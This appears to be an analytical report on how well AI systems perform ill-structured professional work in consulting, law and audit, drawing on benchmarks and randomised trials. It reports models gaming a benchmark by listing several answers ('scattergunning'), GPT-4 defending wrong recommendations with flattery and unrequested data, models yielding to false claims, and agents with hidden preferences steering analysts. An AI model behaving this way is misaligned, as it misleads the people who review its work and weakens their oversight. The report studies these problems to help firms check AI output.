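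With all the information supplied, models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide whether to request missing information, they solved 4% to 24%. Some requested too little, and others sent many irrelevant questions.

This gap has since narrowed a great deal. In June 2026 the best score in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* was still 27.67%, from Claude Opus 4.7. By October, Scale Labs listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.67% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 65.32%. Muse Wonder's score is within the range that the spring models reached when given all the information. Trinh and colleagues had already found that models can be trained to ask. After they rewarded a fairly small model for well-aimed questions, it asked better ones and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over from one kind of task to the other.

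The benchmark makes asking for help easier than it is in a real office. Its instructions tell the agent that a knowledgeable colleague is available and that it should ask when stuck, and the colleague always knows the answer and never minds the interruption. Agents did less well in AM-Bench, where nobody prompts them to ask. When something was unclear or missing, they asked a question in only about one run in ten in three of the harnesses (the software wrapped around a model), but in more than one run in four in the fourth, with the same models. The choice of harness therefore affects how often a model asks, and a firm can test this before it commits to a product.

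Trinh and colleagues designed most of the gaps so that an agent would find them only after starting work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the data, but only 11% when it had just the task description. Asking an AI system for its questions before it started would have missed most of the gaps, and a control point partway through the work is more likely to catch them.

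Sometimes the answer is in the files and the agent only has to look. In the revised APEX-Agents tasks, details such as a firm's usual method of calculation appear in old emails and documents, and the instructions say so. Bennett and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93.1% of its runs. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%, even though both did considerably better when they searched. A manager would learn more about that failure from a log of what the agent opened than from the finished answer.

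### Whether expressed doubt is a useful warning

Reviewers could save a lot of time if AI systems reliably marked their own weak answers. Wen and colleagues sorted each run by whether the agent asked a question, stated an assumption and carried on, or gave no sign of noticing that anything was missing. The last was the most common. In three of the four conditions, reports with stated assumptions had lost more quality than those without. The researchers suggest this is probably because agents notice large gaps but miss mild ones. A stated assumption is therefore a good reason to check a report closely, but a report without one could still be answering the wrong question.

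Trinh and colleagues found that model families erred in different ways. Some models were confidently wrong and never detected the mistake, while others detected their own uncertainty but made the error anyway. A firm that changes supplier would have to relearn how far to trust answers with and without hedges. The findings don't give a usable cut-off, such as leaving unchecked any answer that the model rates above 90%. To set one, a firm would have to record the model's stated confidence on the firm's own tasks and compare it with the errors that people found.

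In July 2026 Mercor's researchers noticed that models were passing APEX-Agents tasks by listing several answers, one of which was right, a practice they call scattergunning. The new judge gives such an answer zero, and the newest models rarely lose marks for it. A zero is reasonable when the files settle the question, since a banker who has to deliver one valuation can't hand over four. On an ill-structured task, though, a partner may need to see two defensible answers with the reasons for each. If developers train their models to always give one answer, drafts could omit disagreements that a reviewer ought to know about.

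### Messy tasks and whole-product judgement

Harder tasks tend to be longer and less structured, so it is hard to attribute errors to any one of these features. On GDPval, models performed best relative to professionals on tasks of up to two hours, and steadily worse on longer ones. Longer tasks have more steps that can fail, but they probably also leave more unspecified.

METR is a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own. In its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues rated software and research tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether the situation is novel or whether a mistake is irreversible. Among tasks of the same length, models succeeded less often on the messier ones. They improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks, so there was no sign that progress had stalled on the less structured tasks.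 But the tasks averaged only 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8, so the results don't cover most of what a senior professional would call messy.

In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR also compared automatic scoring with human judgement of the whole product. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real programming tasks, and its code passed the automatic tests on 38%. None of the code that reviewers examined was ready to use as submitted, because of problems such as poor documentation.

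That model is long out of date, but current scores show a similar difference. On Mercor's list, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 98.2% on SWE-bench Verified, where automatic tests decide whether the code works. It scores 54.6% on FrontierCode, which was built by people who maintain software projects and tests whether a change would be good enough to accept, including its scope and its fit with the project's conventions. The tasks also differ, so not all of the 44-point gap comes from the stricter standard. A law firm that accepts a memo because every citation exists is using a standard closer to SWE-bench Verified's than to FrontierCode's.

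### Legal research and legal drafting

Law has a longer record of independent testing than consulting or audit. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put more than 200 questions, some resting on a false premise, to legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024. The tools gave false answers, or cited sources that did not support the answer, 17% to 33% of the time. That was better than a general-purpose chatbot of the period, but far worse than some providers had advertised.

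The legal research edition of the *Vals Legal AI Report*, from the evaluation company Vals AI, came out in October 2025. Four AI tools scored between 74% and 78% overall, while lawyers working without AI scored 69%. Magesh and colleagues had tested different tools, so the two studies don't show how much any one product improved. By late 2025, though, it had become more relevant to compare AI's legal research with a lawyer's than with perfect research.

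Answering research questions is only part of legal work. The Harvey LAB benchmark grades finished products such as memos and marked-up contracts. Mercor runs it with Harvey, a supplier of AI to law firms, and attorneys wrote its 1,749 tasks. The best score in November 2026 was 27.4%, from Gemini 4 Argon. Earlier models scored much lower, with 9.4% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Mercor's *Harvey LAB*.

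Gemini 4 Argon scored 82.4% on APEX-Agents, a third of which is corporate law. The two benchmarks differ in both tasks and grading, so the gap between 82.4% and 27.4% can't be attributed to structure alone. But it does mean that no single figure describes how accurate AI is at legal work. A law firm comparing these scores has to check which tasks resemble its own and how complete an answer must be for the grader to accept it.

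Accounting has fewer tests, and they cover preparing accounts more than making audit judgements. The best score in November on Mercor's 100-task APEX-Accounting benchmark was 71.5%.

### One success is weak evidence

An agent that does a task correctly once may fail at it on the next attempt. In the original APEX-Agents tests, Gemini 3 Flash passed 36.7% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts but only 13.4% of them on all eight. Newer models are more consistent. In the September revision, GPT-6 Astra had the best result, passing 56.3% of the tasks on all four attempts, but a firm still couldn't count on it for almost half of them. Bennett and colleagues describe agents that searched the messages for a missing detail in one run but not in the next.

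METR's time horizons show the same pattern in hours. A model's 50% horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, that was about an hour, but its 80% horizon was about 15 minutes. A user who wanted it to succeed 80% of the time therefore had to give it tasks a quarter as long. Most professional firms would want better than 80%. Horizons have grown a great deal since then, but the figure usually quoted is still the 50% horizon.

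A firm trying out a tool can therefore be misled if it runs twenty tasks only once each. Running each task several times takes little extra effort and shows which tasks give unstable results and so need checking every time.

### Tasks without one right answer

All the tests that vary structure start with a task that has a known answer and then degrade it. HiL-Bench includes a gap only if there is exactly one correct way to fill it. AM-Bench uses the original task as the standard for all seven versions. These tests therefore measure ambiguity and missing information, which are two of the four ways a task can lack structure. They cover novelty poorly and don't cover tasks that lack an agreed answer.

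The size of the effect also depends on which gaps the researchers keep. Trinh and colleagues discarded any task that models could pass more than 5% of the time without asking. The drop from 75–89% to 4–24% is therefore partly a result of selection, and it does not show how often an unclear request goes wrong in an office, where many gaps are harmless or easy to guess. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) address this by having agents attempt each reduced task, then sorting the gaps by whether they spoil the outcome, make it vary from run to run, or make no difference. A firm could sort its own standard instructions in the same way.

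Professional benchmarks exclude ill-structured work in another way, because graders need outputs they can assess. GDPval leaves out tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge or on talking to other people. On the remaining tasks, its experts still agreed with each other on only 71% of comparisons. The revised APEX-Agents requires one correct answer for every task. The AI judge's mistakes also matter at the scores systems now reach on it. In Mercor's checks, the judge marked 8.0% of correct items as wrong.

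The results by profession also don't consistently follow how structured the tasks are. Many of the banking tasks in APEX-Agents require a single number as the answer, and in January the best systems passed slightly more of the banking tasks than of the law or consulting tasks. In September, Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* ranked systems by the average share of items they got right, and banking had the lowest score, at 55.7% against about 67% for law and consulting. Partial credit explains some of the reversal, since it can raise the score of a half-right legal memo but not of a wrong number. A number that depends on dozens of earlier steps is also hard to get right, even when the question is clear.

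*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a way to test AI on work that has no answer key. The researchers gave leading AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' original authors graded the results. The agents did all of the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions themselves.

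Two cases are a small sample, and authors who have spent months on a question may be too critical of an approach that differs from theirs. But the method suits professional firms. A partner who has just finished advising on a clause that no court has interpreted can give the same file to an AI system before anyone else has seen the advice. The answer can't be in the training data, and the partner already knows where the difficult judgements were. A firm would learn more about how AI handles its hardest work from ten such trials than from a one-point gain on a leaderboard.

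## Experiments with professionals who used AI on their own kind of work

Benchmark scores don't account for the person using the AI system, who may correct a bad answer or accept it. To measure what people and AI achieve together, researchers randomly assign participants to do the same work with or without AI, so that on average the groups differ only in whether they use it. The idea of a capability frontier comes from the best-known of these experiments, which took place at a consulting firm.

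### The Boston Consulting Group experiment

Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran their experiment in May and June 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), whom they randomly assigned to one of two sets of tasks. In the first, 385 consultants invented a new shoe and planned its launch. Pretests had shown that OpenAI's GPT-4, then the most capable model available, could do this work well. In the second, 373 consultants advised a fictional company on its brands. The researchers had revised this case until GPT-4 could not solve it from the instructions and files alone.

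Within each set, about a third of the consultants worked without AI and a third used GPT-4. The rest used GPT-4 after receiving a prompting overview, a set of videos and documents on how to get good results from it. Everyone first did a similar task without AI, which gave the researchers a measure of individual skill. The consultants had reasons to try hard, because honest effort counted towards their annual bonus and BCG told supervisors which consultants had finished in the top 20%.

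### A case that misled the model

The brand case resembled those that BCG uses in job interviews. A chief executive wanted to know whether to invest in the company's men's, women's or children's brand to increase revenue. The consultants had up to an hour to write a note of 500 to 750 words that named one brand, gave reasons for the choice and suggested ways to improve that brand. They worked from a spreadsheet of financial results and a file of interviews with company insiders.

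The spreadsheet looked sufficient on its own, but details in the interviews changed what the numbers meant. Only someone who read both together would choose the right brand. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion even when given the interviews, so a consultant who pasted in the whole file would probably get a finished answer that named the wrong brand.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting overview |
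|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Mean time | 2,260 seconds (38 minutes) | 1,853 seconds (31 minutes) | 1,571 seconds (26 minutes) |
| Coherence, rated from 1 to 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

Consultants with GPT-4 made wrong recommendations almost twice as often as those without it, and those who also got the overview did so more than two and a half times as often. Together, the two AI groups were right 65% of the time. The paper's abstract gives the drop in correct answers as 19%, but this is 19 percentage points, or a relative drop of about 23%. Most consultants with AI still chose the right brand, so they can't all have copied the model's answer.

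The overview may have made things worse, but the evidence for that is weaker. If it had no effect, a gap as large as the one between 71% and 60% would occur by chance about one time in twelve. Consultants who received the overview also finished sooner, possibly because they trusted the tool more, but the study didn't establish why.

By Lijo's method of working backwards from the time saved, using AI was a poor trade. With the overview, AI saved 11.5 minutes per note but added about 25 wrong notes per hundred, so it was worthwhile only if each wrong note did less harm than the loss of 47 minutes. For GPT-4 without the overview, the figure was 49 minutes. A company that invests in the wrong brand would lose far more than that.

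### More coherent and less correct

Business students and BCG consultants from outside the experiment rated how clear, persuasive and coherent each note was, without knowing which brand was right. The higher scores therefore mean that AI improved the argument as a piece of writing, whether or not the argument supported the right conclusion.

Among notes written without AI, correct ones scored 6.0 on average for quality of argument and wrong ones 5.3, so how well a note was argued gave readers a slight clue to whether it was correct. Wrong notes written with AI scored roughly 6.8 to 7.1, after adjustment for differences between the consultants, which was higher than correct notes written without AI. These averages are uncertain because only 105 of the notes were wrong, and 20 of those came from the group without AI.

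A manager who has learned to distrust clumsy drafts would misjudge which drafts here need the closest checking. Checking the figures against the spreadsheet might not help either. The manager would have to go back to the interviews and look for anything that contradicts the recommendation.

### The gains on the shoe tasks

The other consultants had 90 minutes for 18 short tasks, such as proposing ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. Three business students graded each answer from 1 to 10.

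| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean quality | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Share of tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Time to reach the last task | 84 minutes | 61 minutes | 65 minutes |

Quality rose by 30% with GPT-4 alone and by 34% with GPT-4 and the prompting overview. A firm that tested its prompting training only on tasks like these would have judged it a success.

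AI also made wrong brand notes more persuasive, so the higher grades may simply reflect polished prose. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had product-design students with footwear experience grade the answers again, and the gains were slightly larger. When similar specialists rated the shoe ideas one at a time and only for creativity, however, AI improved them by 12% to 14%, less than the headline figure.

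*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* notes that ideas also varied less among the consultants who had GPT-4. Two people who use the same model are therefore not fully independent checks on each other.

### How far the consulting result carries

The harm on the brand case is too large to be due to chance, but it comes from one case, which the researchers selected because the model failed at it. The experiment therefore can't show how often consultants meet such cases. The researchers registered their design and main analyses in advance, but the registration didn't describe the tasks in detail or mention a jagged frontier, so the frontier is a later interpretation.

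The brand case was well structured despite its appearance, with a clear goal, a complete file and a single answer that counted as correct. The shoe tasks, where AI helped, were more open-ended. The experiment therefore does not show that AI fails when tasks are less structured.

The 2023 version of GPT-4 is long obsolete. A current model might well solve the brand case, given the latest scores on APEX-Agents, whose tasks also depend on details in project files. Dell'Acqua and colleagues expect new models to bring more tasks inside the frontier. In their robustness checks, they regraded the 2023 answers but didn't repeat the experiment with a later model.

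Repeating the experiment with the same case would mostly measure how much the models have improved. To learn whether AI still misleads consultants, researchers would need a new case that current models get wrong. The effect could be smaller because people have had three years to learn that these models make mistakes, or larger if people check more reliable models less closely.

The experiment also did not include a manager's review of the drafts. If a manager caught 80% of the wrong notes in every group, about 3 wrong notes in every 100 written would get past review without AI, and about 8 with GPT-4 and the overview. The second figure would be higher if errors were harder to spot in more persuasive notes.

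### Legal drafting and analysis

The first legal experiments used the same generation of models. In *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, Choi and Schwarcz (2023) gave students law school exams with and without GPT-4. GPT-4 helped on simple multiple-choice questions but not on complex essays. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave students realistic legal tasks. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

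*AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), by Daniel Schwarcz, Sam Manning and colleagues, was a later, larger trial that tested two newer AI tools with 127 law students, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025). One was OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. The other was Vincent AI, from the legal publisher vLex, which used retrieval, meaning it looked up legal sources and based its answers on them.

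Each student did two assignments without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI. The assignments reflected the work of a first- or second-year associate. Graders marked them without knowing which tool the student had used, and Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, lists their criteria as accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism. Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance* gives the results by task:

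| Assignment | Higher overall quality with o1-preview? | Higher overall quality with Vincent AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Email to a client | No clear gain | Yes |
| Legal memo for a partner | Yes | Yes |
| Non-disclosure agreement | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| Motion to consolidate (a request to join court cases) | Yes | Yes |
| Persuasive letter on a non-compete clause | Yes | No clear gain |
| Analysis of a complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit) | Yes | Yes |

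Where quality rose, the gains were 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent AI. Both tools also saved time on five of the six assignments, by up to 28% with o1-preview and 37% with Vincent AI. The trial included only one contract, the non-disclosure agreement, so the result for that assignment doesn't establish that AI is worse at contracts than at litigation.

The gains came mostly from clearer, better organised and more professional writing. With o1-preview, the legal analysis also improved on three assignments. Neither tool consistently improved accuracy. Accuracy rose with o1-preview on the analysis of a complaint, where students had to concentrate on a single document, and fell with Vincent AI on one assignment. As in the brand case, presentation improved more reliably than correctness, but the students didn't have the broad loss of accuracy that the consultants did.

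Graders found 11 hallucinations in the work done with o1-preview, 3 in the work done with Vincent AI and 4 in the work done without AI, with about 250 assignments in each group. This pattern is consistent with retrieval keeping a model closer to its sources, but the counts are small. If o1-preview made no difference, a gap as wide as 11 to 4 would still arise by chance about one time in eight. Students also made things up when they worked without AI, so a firm that checks only AI-assisted drafts for invented material would miss some.

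The quality of the students' work improved more with o1-preview than with Vincent AI, but the students thought Vincent AI had helped more with quality and o1-preview more with speed. A firm that chooses between tools by asking its associates could therefore pick the wrong one.

### The 2026 legal trial

Schwarcz and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota published a follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, in April 2026. It tested whether lawyers who use AI early in a project understand the law less well later on. About 100 students took part, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* Newer Gemini models had already replaced that version by the time the paper appeared.

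The subject was restrictions that stay attached to personal property when it changes hands, which is unfamiliar to most lawyers. Students had 75 minutes to write a memo stating the rule from five sources, and half of them used AI. Everyone then answered six multiple-choice questions without notes or AI, and spent up to an hour writing a second memo that applied the rule to a client's problem, again without AI. Finally, they had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

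AI improved law students' first memos by 50% to 70%, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. The students who had used AI also wrote better second memos than the others, though everyone wrote those without it. The researchers had predicted that using AI would weaken comprehension, but they concluded that early use gave students a firmer grasp of the law.

At least part of that result has a simpler explanation. Students could consult their first memo while writing the second, so those who had used AI for the first had better notes to work from. A firm benefits either way. But a partner who relies on an associate to question the AI system's account of the law needs the associate to understand the law, and better notes don't guarantee that.

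The last stage, in which students revised their memos with AI, is the only one where AI seems to have done harm. Weak memos often improved, but some of the stronger ones got worse. Schwarcz told Law360 that tiredness and time pressure may have contributed (*In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*). He advised lawyers to limit their use of AI when tired or on a tight deadline.

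I would treat this finding with caution. Grading is imprecise, so a very high first score is probably partly due to luck, and the memo would tend to score lower on a second grading even if nobody had changed a word. The same effect makes the weakest memos appear to improve. Because no group revised without AI, it is hard to tell how much of the decline came from Gemini.

### Checking a court file against a list

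In the clearest success in law, the students had a fixed list of questions to answer. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied cases in which a company had bought an unpaid debt and sued the debtor, who never responded. Before the court grants such a claim by default, somebody has to confirm that the papers meet certain legal requirements. The files average about 55 pages, and in Los Angeles the court's attorneys have about four minutes for each.

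Worledge and colleagues trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each of them 12 cases, with a ten-minute limit per case. Half the students saw recommendations from a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The tool marked whether the file met each requirement and linked to the passage or table it relied on. The researchers compared the students' decisions with the majority view of three trained annotators.

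| Requirement | Correct without AI | Correct with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 78% | 88% | 34% |
| Amount owed when the original lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's last known address | 85% | 92% | 31% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% (could be chance) | 18% (could be chance) |
| Amount requested matches the original claim | 90% | 91% (could be chance) | 24% |

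The sample contained no defects to find on two other requirements. The three clearest gains were on facts that a reader would otherwise have to search many pages to find, and that a link makes easy to confirm. The benefit was less certain for the chain of ownership, which takes more reasoning because the reader has to connect several transfers. This fits the earlier argument that delegation is most useful when checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

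Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Students with the tool found 94% of the errors in the amount requested, compared with 61% for students without it. But both groups found only half of the defects in the chain of ownership, and students with the tool found slightly fewer of the defective addresses. There were few defects of each kind (18 in the amounts, 19 in the addresses and 6 in the chain). Even so, higher overall accuracy doesn't guarantee a higher detection rate for each kind of error.

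The students without AI were a stronger baseline than the court's usual review. In a random sample of 92 real requests, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects serious enough for rejection, and the court had granted all six. The students without AI rejected 73% of the cases with such defects. They had a written checklist and more than twice as much time as court staff, so a court that provided both could probably catch many of these errors without AI.

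### Audit and accounting

None of these trials involved auditors or accountants. Randomised evidence on demanding professional work is scarce. The *AI and jobs* review identified only four recent trials of generative AI on complex tasks, including the BCG experiment, the 2025 law trial and a study of graduate students writing professional memos. The best available evidence for audit judgements therefore comes from studies of similar work.

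Checking debt claims resembles routine audit work, in which someone compares a stated amount with the supporting documents. The gains in speed and accuracy might well carry over to such work, provided the tool links each answer to its evidence.

The brand case is closer to an impairment review. Managers supply a forecast that looks complete, but a remark in the board minutes or an interview may undermine it. An auditor who asks an AI system whether the forecast is reasonable could get a well-argued yes that gives the remark too little weight. Auditors have a duty to look for evidence that contradicts management, and the consultants had no such instruction, but it would take an experiment to show whether that duty would protect auditors from this error.

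Such a trial could plant a contradiction in an otherwise complete file and have auditors reach a conclusion with or without AI. Experts would have to agree beforehand on a range of acceptable answers. The researchers could also check whether the auditors noted the contradiction in the audit file. An auditor who noted it and explained why it didn't matter would have done better work than one who reached the same conclusion without noticing it.

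### Whether skill or experience protects people

In both consulting and law, AI did harm when its output replaced something better that the person already had. The consultants had interviews that contradicted the model's answer, and some of the law students had written a good memo before asking Gemini to revise it. The debt tool instead directed users back to the evidence.

The evidence is mixed on whether skilled people are better at resisting bad AI suggestions. On the shoe tasks, consultants who scored in the lower half on the first test gained more than those in the upper half, though both groups gained. According to Dell'Acqua and colleagues' summary of Choi and Schwarcz's law exams, weak students improved greatly with GPT-4 while strong students did worse. They also cite a study of small businesses in Kenya in which AI advice instead helped strong performers and tended to hurt weak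 ones.

These findings may be compatible. A strong student who uses the model's text in an exam essay may be replacing good work with average work. An entrepreneur has to decide which general advice suits the business, and a strong entrepreneur probably chooses better. If so, skill helps when people use it to choose among the AI's suggestions, but is wasted when they let the AI do the work for them.

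On the brand case, consultants who had been at BCG for a year or less were about 12 percentage points less likely to choose the right brand than longer-serving colleagues with similar results on the first task. That gap is an average across consultants with and without AI, so it shows that experienced consultants were better at the case, but not whether AI misled them any less. Openness to new technology made no measurable difference.

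All of the consultants were early in their careers and the legal trials used students, so the experiments included no partners with twenty years of practice. The tasks would also have kept such partners from using some of what they know, because each came with a complete file about a client nobody had met. In practice, a partner might reject a confident recommendation because they remember that the client tried the same thing five years ago and it failed.

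## Experiments on whether people catch AI errors

The consulting and legal trials graded finished work, so when a consultant recommended the wrong brand, the grade didn't show whether the consultant had missed GPT-4's mistake or had questioned it and then accepted the model's justification for it.

### When consultants challenged GPT-4

In *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, Randazzo, Joshi and colleagues studied the chat logs of BCG consultants who worked on the brand case with GPT-4. According to State of AI, a site that publishes briefings for executives, the consultants challenged the model's answers by checking facts, pointing out inconsistencies, or disagreeing and proposing an alternative.

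When consultants questioned GPT-4's recommendation, its replies kept defending it. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* reports that the replies first added statistics supporting the recommended brand. After more questions, they became emotional, with apologies, flattery and promises of greater effort. Eventually they combined claims about credibility, logical arguments and appeals to partnership. Some replies admitted an error but called it minor, and one blamed the consultant for not supplying any financial data. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model also gave users large amounts of data and analysis they had not requested.

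A busy reviewer could easily mistake such a reply for a correction because it opens with an apology and contains new figures. The quickest way to tell is to check whether the recommendation has changed.

### How many consultants took part

Accounts of the study differ on its size. Walsh gives 72 consultants and 4,339 prompts, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244 consultants. Skills4Good AI's *Is AI persuasion bombing you*, a newsletter from a company that sells courses on checking AI, mentions 132 attempts to validate an answer. The figures are consistent if 244 consultants used GPT-4 and 72 of them challenged it a total of 132 times. The average would then be about 18 prompts per consultant, which is plausible for an hour's work, compared with 60 if only 72 people had written them all.

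The 244 consultants in the persuasion study are almost certainly the ones who had AI for the brand case in the BCG experiment. The firm, the model and the task are the same, and Dell'Acqua worked on both studies. In the BCG experiment, 85 of the notes written with AI were wrong, or 35%, which implies about 243 people. So the persuasion study is a closer look at the earlier experiment and doesn't add independent evidence that AI misleads consultants.

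On this reading, about 70% of the consultants never challenged GPT-4 in the chat, even though the researchers had designed the case so that the model would get it wrong. Some may have checked its answer against the spreadsheet without typing anything. But a firm should probably worry more about people who never challenge the model than about how it replies to those who do.

### Objections to the persuasion study

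Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on online learning, objects that the study used a model from 2023 and doubts that the business case has a correct answer. The second objection is weaker, since 84% of the consultants who worked without AI chose the brand that the researchers counted as right. Downes also points out that a model asked to validate its answer defends it, as people do. Many of the consultants' questions asked for clarification or justification, so some of the extra argument was what they had requested.

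The number of persuasive replies also doesn't measure how many people were persuaded. Consultants chose whether to challenge the model, and those who did may have been more sceptical or more confused than the rest. To isolate the effect of the replies, researchers would have to randomly assign consultants to a model that defends its answers or one that reconsiders them.

Other models sometimes make the opposite mistake and agree with false claims. Inc. Russia reports a test of seven older models by researchers at the University of Arizona, who repeated each of 100 false claims up to 50 times. GPT-3.5 agreed with 3 of the claims at the start and 18 by the end. When the researchers argued for the claims instead of just repeating them, most models agreed less often, but DeepSeek-R1's agreement rate rose from 1% to 22.2%, though some of that agreement may have been sarcastic. When asked to reconsider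 the false claims they had accepted, four of the seven models corrected all of them.

A model's reply to a challenge is informative only if it depends on whether the first answer was right. Suppose a reviewer thinks an answer has a 30% chance of being wrong, and the model defends 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. After a defence, the chance that the answer is wrong is 0.21/(0.21 + 0.63), or 25%, so the reviewer has learned very little, however good the defence sounded. These rates are invented, but a firm could measure the real ones by challenging the model on answers already known to be right or wrong.

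### Why the replies may persuade

Better evidence on persuasion comes from outside professional work. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (*AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, 2026) compared AI systems with professional canvassers, champion debaters and other people in four experiments with 6,923 people. The AI systems were more persuasive, even after the experts had practised against them. But coached experts could match an AI system restricted to human reply speed and message length, which suggests that much of the AI systems' advantage comes from producing a lot of information quickly.

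Stafford similarly argues in *Language models are persuasive* that models persuade mainly by citing evidence and making arguments, more than by using psychological tricks. That is reassuring when the evidence is sound, but a reviewer who gets ten new figures after every question has ten more things to check. Limiting the length of replies might therefore help reviewers more than teaching them to recognise flattery. However, Hackenburg and colleagues studied persuasion in conversation, and checking professional work may be different.

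### Judgement calls with a newer AI system

An experiment by Anthropic comes closer to tasks without an agreed answer. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a news report in Russian, describes how 50 professional analysts used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to evaluate a fictional farming cooperative's advice scheme. The analysts had to make four decisions about method, such as how to measure productivity and which farms to include. Each decision had two defensible options that led to different results.

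The researchers tossed a coin to decide which option each agent would favour, and didn't tell the analysts. They instructed the agents to argue persuasively without distorting the data, and to change position if the evidence favoured the other option.

Analysts matched the agent's choice 86% of the time, compared with about half the time if they had ignored it. Those who already had a view abandoned it in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed, but in only 6% when it agreed. Afterwards, 52% of the analysts regarded the final recommendation as more their own than the AI's, but the agents had influenced these analysts about as much as they had influenced the rest.

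Both options were reasonable, so nobody missed an error here. This is still a problem for a firm, because a partner who reviews such work sees a defensible choice with good arguments and has no reason to suspect that it was made at random.

The agents had less influence on whether to extend the scheme to all members. Of the analysts whose agent recommended extending it, 54% did the same, compared with 36% of those whose agent advised against extending it. With so few analysts, this gap could easily be chance. The researchers say the agents had less influence here because the analysts could by then compare calculated results with a threshold. If so, the influence was weaker where the task had more structure, although earlier choices could still have changed those results.

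Anthropic strengthened the agents' preferences for the experiment, so the effect could be smaller in ordinary work. The results show how much a one-sided agent can sway professionals on questions of judgement, but not how often agents are one-sided.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The theory of checking predicts that people will check a more accurate system less. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* by asking 181 professional recruiters to each decide which of 44 job applicants to interview. The job required mathematical ability, and the applications came from an international survey that had tested respondents' maths, so every decision had a right answer.

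The AI in this experiment was a predictive algorithm, not a language model. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work without it or with a version that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. Recruiters knew roughly how accurate their version was, and they practised on eight applications with feedback after each. The table covers the next 32 applications, for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. The figures are adjusted for differences between recruiters.

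| Accuracy of the AI | Recruiters followed it | Correct decisions | Accuracy score (1 to 10) | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 19 |
| Fully correct | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 19 |

The clearest result, in the last column, is that recruiters with the 75% version spent about 50% longer on each application than those with the 85% version. But recruiters with the 85% version weren't measurably faster than those without AI. This fits better with the weaker AI making people more careful than with the better AI making them careless.

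The extra care made little difference. The one-point gap in correct decisions between the two imperfect versions could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The accuracy score, which also takes account of the recruiters' confidence, was better with the weaker AI, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05 to 0.06).

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. He notes that the instructions described the 85% version as performing "very well" and the other as performing "well", so the wording may have mattered more than the AI's accuracy. He also quotes a popular book in which recruiters with the better AI do worse than those with no AI, but Dell'Acqua's figures show them doing about the same or slightly better.

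Collins's main objection is that the better AI would have been right 85% of the time on its own, but accuracy fell to about 74% with a recruiter in charge. The experiment is therefore not a good reason for a firm to buy a less accurate system.

### Overruling right answers

The same results give a rough idea of how well the recruiters told good advice from bad. They followed the 85% accurate version 73.9% of the time and were right 74.4% of the time. If these averages can be combined, the recruiters overruled about 52% of its wrong recommendations and about 22% of its right ones.

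The same calculation for the 75% version gives a detection rate of about 95%, which is hard to believe of people who were right only 72% of the time unaided. The recruiters also reportedly agreed with the AI only 53% of the time, which is strangely low, because recruiters who ignored it would have agreed with it about 61% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated to its own. The estimates for the 85% version therefore deserve some caution too.

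They still illustrate a general condition. Suppose an AI system is right with probability A, and a reviewer overrules a share f of its wrong answers and a share g of its right ones. On a yes-or-no decision, review makes the result more accurate only if

f × (1 − A) > g × A

When the AI system is right 85% of the time, a reviewer who catches 52% of its errors must overrule fewer than about 9% of its right answers for the review to raise accuracy. When the system is right 95% of the time, the limit is about 4%, even for a reviewer who catches 80% of the errors. As the system improves, unnecessary corrections come to do more harm than missed errors.

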